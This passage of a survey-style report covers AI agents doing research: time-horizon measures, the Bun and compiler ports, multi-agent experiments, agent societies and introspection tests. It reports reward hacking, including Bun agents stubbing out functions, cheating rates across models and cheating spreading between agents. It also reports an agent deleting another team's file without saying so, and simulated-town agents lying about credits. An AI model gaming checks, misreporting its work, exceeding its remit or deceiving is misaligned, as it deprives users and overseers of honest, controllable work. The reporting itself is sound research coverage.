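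Hardware and methods are even harder to separate when AI systems do some of the research. If an AI system running on thousands of processors finds a more efficient way to train the next model, a calculation like Ho and colleagues' counts the result as a better method, even though much of the search depended on compute. The search still requires a goal, experiments that can distinguish good ideas from bad ones, and, for now, people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

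## AI agents that work unattended for hours or days

The AI systems that help with research at Anthropic do much of that work as agents. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program, the harness, calls repeatedly. In each round, the model receives a description of the task and what has happened so far, and replies with an action, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The harness adds the result to the text for the next round. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished or when the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

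The model's parameters normally stay the same throughout, so everything it has learned about the job has to be in that text. The text has a maximum length, which a job of several days will exceed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two remedies: the harness can compress the earlier part of the text, or the agent can keep notes in files and reread them later. A fresh copy of the model can then continue the job from the notes, though any mistakes in them will carry over.

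An agent that sees the results of its actions can repair its mistakes. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it finishes a hundred-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% without the fixes. Error messages and tests can therefore matter as much as a better model.

### Degrees of supervision

Two projects that both ran "unattended" for a week may have had very different amounts of human help, because the term covers every level of supervision except the closest, in which a person approves each command before the harness runs it. With less supervision, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. With even less, the person looks only at the finished work or leaves that to an automatic test.

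A person who checks only the result needs a reliable way to tell a good result from a bad one. Tests can often do this for a program, but checking a research plan or a legal argument may take nearly as long as doing the work.

### Time horizons

METR usually measures what agents can do by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes in half its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, it counts as four hours long, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is four. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

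Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This curve fits all three results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/4)

Here t is the length of the task in hours. The curve crosses 50% at four hours, so that is the agent's time horizon. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, its tasks can be no longer than an hour.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep running. Agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete, but a stuck agent can run all week. An agent's chance of completing a task as long as its horizon also varies from task to task, rather than always being 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed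 about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

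The trend is clearer than any single figure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The older task collection had few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and specialists had been timed on only a few of those. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

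These tasks also suit agents unusually well, because they have complete instructions and a clear test of success. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

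Newer models have generally had more compute, better training and better harnesses. The trend toward longer horizons combines the effects of all three, so it doesn't measure the effect of hardware alone.

### The Bun port

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

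Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for all the agents. Other agents worked out when each piece of data should be released and recorded this in a shared table. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. In the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds, so no person could have approved each one.

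Sumner still intervened often. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work because they shared a folder and used commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change in it. He banned those commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the folder. When he asked them to make every part of the program compile (pass Rust's checks and become runnable), they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He usually corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code.

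Bun's existing collection of tests was probably the most valuable thing people supplied. It made more than a million checks and worked on both versions because it was written in a third language. The number of files with failing tests fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on six kinds of computer, after confirming that the agents had not skipped any.

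Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs, by Sumner's count. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in his installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool, so the company was evidently using the port in a real product.

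The port used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it. Much of the work was done on one file or one error at a time, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the port doesn't show that the agents had a time horizon of years.

Running many agents still made a practical difference. If 64 agents had worked without a break for 11 days, one agent would have needed 704 days for the same work. By then the original program would have changed a great deal. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives this as the usual reason rewrites overrun, because the team has to copy each new feature into the new version, and a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. More hardware made the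 project feasible, although no agent had to do anything that one working alone could not.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a team of agents more freedom. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch, in about 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The result could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, for three kinds of processor.

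No agent was in charge. Each chose its own next task and claimed it by leaving a file in a shared folder. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to Linux, a single huge test, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

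Carlini solved this by using GCC, a compiler that people had developed over decades. He had GCC compile most of Linux and used the new compiler for only a random selection of files, so different agents ran into different bugs. Like Sumner, he left the code to the agents and focused on the tests and the agents' working conditions. The new compiler still relied on GCC for a small step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than GCC's.

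### Research tasks at OpenAI

Both projects had an unusually clear goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on the more varied work that the company's researchers give to agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

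A success rate of about one half on tasks of two to four hours is far lower than one might expect from a 27-hour horizon. The two figures cover different models and tasks, but METR's explanations of its method suggest several reasons for the gap. Its tasks require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code, and the people it times also start without that knowledge. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge all of the work instead of running an automatic test, since a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

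### When more agents help

Adding agents speeds up only the parts of a job that can be done at the same time. If a tenth of the job has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, 64 agents finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. These figures don't include the time agents spend reading each other's messages.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of team, model and task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45% of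 the tasks.

The way a team was organised affected how mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working independently, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for a team with a coordinator. They kept the computing budgets comparable, so any computing a team used for discussion left less for the work itself.

A single agent can do the work of some teams with fewer tokens. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) compared three small teams with a single agent that performed all of a team's roles in one reply. In one team, for example, one agent planned a calculation, another did it and a third checked it. The single agent's accuracy was between two percentage points lower and four points higher than the team's, and it used 54% fewer tokens on average. The experiment is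 weak evidence about long projects because it used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and its programming test checked only that the code had valid syntax.

Li also lists cases where this replacement should fail, such as when agents need private information, have opposing goals or must produce independent attempts. The Bun reviewers are one such case, since they were useful partly because they had not seen the translator's reasoning. A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from. When Li gave one agent between 5 and 200 written skills, it chose correctly until the collection reached a certain size, and then its accuracy fell sharply, especially if many of the skills were similar.

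### Cheating on tasks

The placeholders in the Bun port are a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test of success without doing the job. Reward hacking is one of the clearest examples of agents doing something their users did not intend. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

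In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

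The news site InternetUA gave more of the rates in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rates differ greatly, even among models available at the same time.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
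| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, matters for agents that do a lot of work, because it implies a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating in a hundred independent runs. The scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often users will see cheating.

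Cheating does not seem to disappear simply because models get larger, though outsiders can't check this directly because developers don't publish the sizes of these models. Grok 4 had one of the largest training runs known in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a later model in the same series cheated about half the time. The cheating rates of Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although the same company made all three with access to the same hardware.

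Differences in training are a more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long reasoning, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including cheating if it passes the check. Using more compute for this training would then produce more cheating, unless the developer improved the checks. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

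The table doesn't rule out an effect of size. Google sells its Flash models as fast and cheap, and a weaker model may cheat more often because it can't do the task honestly. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them the same test.

Reports from users suggest that cheating is a small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% concerned agents that did more than their users had asked, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. The model rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the complaints, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about a job that went well.

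Cheating can also spread between agents in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

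Even when a cheat was marked as rejected, most agents that saw it copied it. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. When agents that had seen one were given a different problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see only its neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both groups had the same models and tasks, so an agent's behaviour depended heavily on what its neighbours had done. As with the Morris worm, the effect came from the connections between programs, and testing one program alone would not have shown it.

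## Societies of AI agents left to themselves

Vaid's agents all had problems to solve. Other researchers have put agents together without a common task and watched how they treat each other. The groups have ranged from ten agents in a simulated town to more than two million on a social network. Large groups of people develop customs, laws and quarrels that nobody plans. If numbers alone are enough to produce these, large groups of agents should develop them too.

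### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built to observe agents over weeks instead of hours. They ran five copies for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In each of four towns, a single model controlled all the agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town used a mixture of the four models. The map, rules, ten characters and starting resources were the same in every town.

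Agents have more than 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places, such as the town hall. Each agent has a store of memories, a diary and a record of its relationships. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. They start with three credits and can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Any agent can propose a law, which passes if at least 70% of the agents vote for it. A successful proposal can change the constitution, add a tool or permanently remove an agent.

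The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents had working tools to punch, threaten and rob each other and to set buildings on fire. They could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

The crime counts in this table come from the company's web page, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures from the paper.

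| Models in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues counted 237 crimes rather than 352, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues consider closer to rubber-stamping than to debate. They committed no crimes but told more confirmed lies than the agents in any other town. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's records showed that it had some. The mixed town had seven such cases, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three.

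The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and all of them died within a week because they did too little to stay alive. The Grok agents all died within four days. Their town's 180 crimes were probably not the direct cause, although the headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, put the crimes next to the extinction. An agent in this world can die only by running out of energy or through a vote to remove it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that the Grok agents had apparently run out of energy, sometimes while they still had credits to recharge.

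Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup several times with broadly consistent outcomes, but they give figures for only one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs, say each world ran only once. Either way, the exact numbers deserve little weight, because in five runs of the rebuilt town with the same rules and Grok model, the agents committed 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes. The gap between no crimes and 683 is so large that the models probably behaved differently, but one run of each can't support a ranking. Akkil and colleagues don't offer one, and they note that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

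### What the instructions already suggested

Much of what the agents did followed hints in their instructions. Every agent had to keep up its "influence", and the prompt listed several ways to do so, from getting laws passed to punching, threatening or kissing other agents. The designers added that violence was criminal. They also wrote a role for each of the ten characters. One character, Anchor, had the role of "manufacturing productive conflict", including through physical confrontation.

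In one set of runs of the rebuilt town, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had adjusted their version until it was about as violent as the original Grok town, so their result doesn't independently confirm the original. It is still good evidence that a few sentences of instruction can account for most of the violence in a town. But Anchor's role did not determine everything. In the original mixed town, where Gemini controlled Anchor, Anchor committed three of the 237 crimes, while two other Gemini characters, Flora and Mira, committed 216.

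The agents' more constructive behaviour also followed hints. In the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed one of the first laws, a tax on inaction. Flora's instructions were to push for taxes and penalties until "doing nothing is expensive", so the law was barely emergent. A better example of emergent behaviour comes from the mixed town, where an agent called Lovely built a brick monument to agents that had died. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's shared history, but nobody had mentioned a monument.

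The Claude town stayed peaceful, while the Grok and Gemini towns did not. All five towns had the same instructions, so this difference must come from the models or from chance.

Emergence AI ran the study, and its own employees wrote the paper. The company builds agents for businesses and systems to coordinate them, according to the news site Verdict. It concludes from the study that future agents will need formally verified safety systems. That may be true, but a few runs of a simulated town are weak evidence for it, and the company has a commercial interest in how businesses control their agents. Outsiders can check the prompts and logs, but not the program that ran the town, which the company has not released.

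### Claude agents in the mixed town

Two of the ten agents in the mixed town used Claude. Of their 8,168 actions, three were violations, all by Kade, whose role was to take risks. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the Claude town, the same character committed no violations in 1,826 actions.

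Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for an agent's behaviour depending partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further on its web page and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Three acts of retaliation against one arsonist are weak evidence for either claim. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent picked up its neighbours' habits or would have retaliated in any town.

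The Grok agents changed more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. However, Grok controlled only three characters in the mixed town, and Anchor and Flora were not among them. Part of the drop may therefore come from the different roles rather than better-behaved neighbours.

### The naming game

Emergence World can't show what happens as a group grows, because every town had ten agents. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a much simpler experiment that can show this. It tested whether agents without a leader would agree on a name for something.

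The experiment used 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five encounters. The prompt described a game between two players without mentioning a group, and the agents received no reward for agreement across the group.

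Two agents choosing at random among ten letters would match one time in ten. But with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on a single letter by round 15, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer.

Groups were more likely to settle on some letters than others. In one version, agents chose between Q and M. With no memory of earlier encounters, agents of all four models picked each letter about half the time. But all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result could be luck, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but the Llama results are too uneven for that.

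The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After its first encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch. If agents did only this, a mismatched pair would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. The balance shifts when one agent switches and the other doesn't. An agent that had first matched on M and then failed with it kept M 16% of the time, but an agent with the same history for Q kept Q 6% of the time. Over many encounters, small differences like this can lead the whole group to settle on M.

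### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always chose the other one. They increased the number of these committed agents until the rest of the group switched.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
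|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. With Llama 2, two-thirds of the group had to be committed agents to overturn M, whereas experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. The Llama 3 test used a shorter memory as well as a larger group, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. But the three groups of 24 differed only in their model, and overturning the same letter took between 5 and 16 committed agents.

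### What changes in larger groups

Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds as smaller groups. To study much larger groups, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its choice in every possible state of memory and stored the probabilities in a table (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). With two words and five remembered encounters, for example, there are only 1,024 full memories. The program could then look up the probabilities for each agent's choice instead of running the model again.

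As groups grew, the same word won more often, until it won every time. When groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size, from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%.

This is partly because luck averages out in large groups. Suppose each agent has a 52% chance of picking M, and the group adopts whichever letter most of its members picked. A group of 25 adopts M 58% of the time, a group of 1,001 about 90% of the time, and a group of 10,001 almost always. In the naming game, agents also react to each other, but small groups still depend on chance early matches, while large groups follow the underlying bias.

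For very large groups, Flint and colleagues used an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and t is time. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the second represents agents entering it. The equation is deterministic and does not include the number of agents, so once a group is large enough to follow it, adding more agents does not change how the shares evolve.

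The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", but Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Group size also sometimes changed the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For two other pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to agree.

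The choice of model could reverse the result too. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also reports a fairly modest effect of group size. Across groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence on each agent stayed the same or increased slightly with group size, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken.

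These results are emergent in the broad sense, since nobody chose the winning word or could identify it from an agent's first choice. But Flint and colleagues could calculate them from one model's responses and the rules of the game. In most of their tests, larger groups were also easier to predict than smaller ones, which is nearly the opposite of the popular idea that a network starts to behave surprisingly once it is large enough.

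### Moltbook

Moltbook is a much larger case, though not a controlled experiment. It is a social network similar to Reddit that opened in late January 2026 and admits only AI agents. Many of them are assistants or coding agents that people use for other work. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's own totals of about 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post came from a different agent, nearly half of the agents never wrote one.

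Some observers described Moltbook as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), and screenshots of posts led to headlines about AI consciousness. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. A person with an API key, a password that programs use, could post as any registered agent. A study of the site's first three days concluded that nobody could reliably separate human from AI writing. Even when an agent wrote a post, the idea may have been its owner's, so it is uncertain how much of Moltbook's content came from people.

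Studies of the posts as a whole found a lot of activity but little mutual influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that, despite the site's size and activity, agents had not adapted to one another or developed lasting influence or shared points of reference. It assumed that every account belonged to an agent, so some of its data may come from humans. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* looked for back-and-forth conversation and suggested that the site might be mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, but it did not rule out that agents have a different kind of social behaviour.

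*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts on the site received about 97% of all upvotes. Agents may have responded to these votes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which they shifted their writing towards the kinds of posts that earned upvotes. If both findings are right, agents reacted more to the scoring than to each other.

In the naming game, 24 agents agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, while more than two million accounts on Moltbook developed few shared norms, if any. The rules probably explain this difference better than the number of agents does. In the naming game, every agent had to interact with a partner, saw the result in its next prompt and gained points if they chose the same letter. On Moltbook, an agent could post without reading any replies and gained nothing by agreeing with others. Nobody has run Moltbook with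 different rules, so this explanation is untested.

### Human stories in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes stories about societies and research on how groups behave. Agents might therefore be reproducing patterns from that text instead of developing new behaviour among themselves. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to the naming game, arguing that models could recognise the game and its goal of agreement between players.

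Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that a model may recognise a coordination game without recognising that a whole population is playing it. When asked, every model they tested answered that it was playing against a single opponent. The models described the best strategy as keeping the first choice that worked. If agents had followed this strategy rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters, the group would never have agreed, and a committed minority could not have overturned a convention. In the original study, groups also favoured one of two strings of random characters, and the training text is unlikely to indicate which random string should win.

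This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were reproducing a remembered result, but a weaker one to the broader claim that they learned how to behave from people. Keeping a choice that works and copying a partner when it fails are ordinary human strategies, and the models probably learned them from human writing.

The objection is stronger for the simulated towns and Moltbook, where agents write freely and nearly everything they do resembles something in fiction or on a forum. Emergence AI highlights an agent called Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A model trained on science fiction could write that line in many situations. *The Moltbook Files* cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training text.

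Training on human stories still doesn't explain which story a group acts out. The models in Emergence World had all learned from large amounts of human writing, and they played the same ten characters in the same town. One group passed laws for two weeks, another set fires, and a third hardly did anything and died. The models' developers had trained them differently after the text-prediction stage, which may explain much of the difference, but Emergence World did not vary that training separately from the rest of the model.

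## Self-knowledge, preferences and consciousness: how far the claim has been carried

A language model trained on human stories can write about having thoughts, wishes and feelings, whether or not it has any. Some people expect large enough systems to actually have them, as in Vinge's remark about networks that "wake up", but a model's own statements can't show whether it does. Researchers can test self-knowledge independently by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its reports change too. They have to infer preferences from a model's choices, and they have no agreed test for consciousness.

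### Injected thoughts

While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used activations to test several of Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. The difference roughly represents the concept of dust. In a new conversation, he added this difference to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. The wording was the same whether or not he injected anything.

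To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before it wrote the injected word, name the concept correctly, and stay coherent. The order matters because an injection also makes a model more likely to write about the concept, and it could then infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where it made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought.

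Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate may not be zero, since a model with a 3% rate would still give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time, but it is clearly far below 20%. Lindsey also injected concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

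In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it, without asking the model to look for anything. When asked about the word afterwards, the model called it an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its account of what it had meant to write depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the transcript.

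Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the other models performance did not closely follow capability. The base models Lindsey tested did no better than chance, because they claimed to notice injections about as often when there were none as when there were.

### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two of the largest publicly available models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials. But they never named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. This suggests that the models could detect something unusual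 but not identify it, and that correct names came mostly from the injection making the word itself more likely.

Injections also produced strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often, so Lederman and Mahowald consider the effect real, though very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication with one of the same models, and its author suspects that Anthropic's training explains the Claude results. The two findings may be compatible, because Lederman and Mahowald kept only injection strengths at which the peak detection rate was at least 25%.

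Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which of the two the model detected. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. The models still could not tell prompt manipulation from injection even when they could choose "the text was manipulated" as a third answer.

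Singh and colleagues compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a limit. The message would often be accurate, but nobody would say that the program was examining its own thoughts. They could not test the Claude models because outsiders can't access those models' activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, without claiming that models lack it.

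Studies of the mechanism suggest it is more complicated than checking a single number against a limit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B has internal features that produce a "no" by default, and a varied set of other features that suppress them when an injection occurs. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also traced reports to particular internal components and interpreted them as a functional form of self-monitoring. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the model's answers still shifted. These results make a simple bias towards "yes" an unlikely explanation, but they fit a detector of unusual states about as well as they fit a model that represents its own thoughts.

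Smaller models have mostly failed to detect interventions. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) took more than 78,000 measurements from eight public models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the models' reports scored 0.5007. Yet in the two models Ferrara checked most carefully, a simple classifier reading the activations correctly identified whether there had been an intervention 75% and 96% of the time, so the models contained information that did not reach their answers.

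### What size and training contribute

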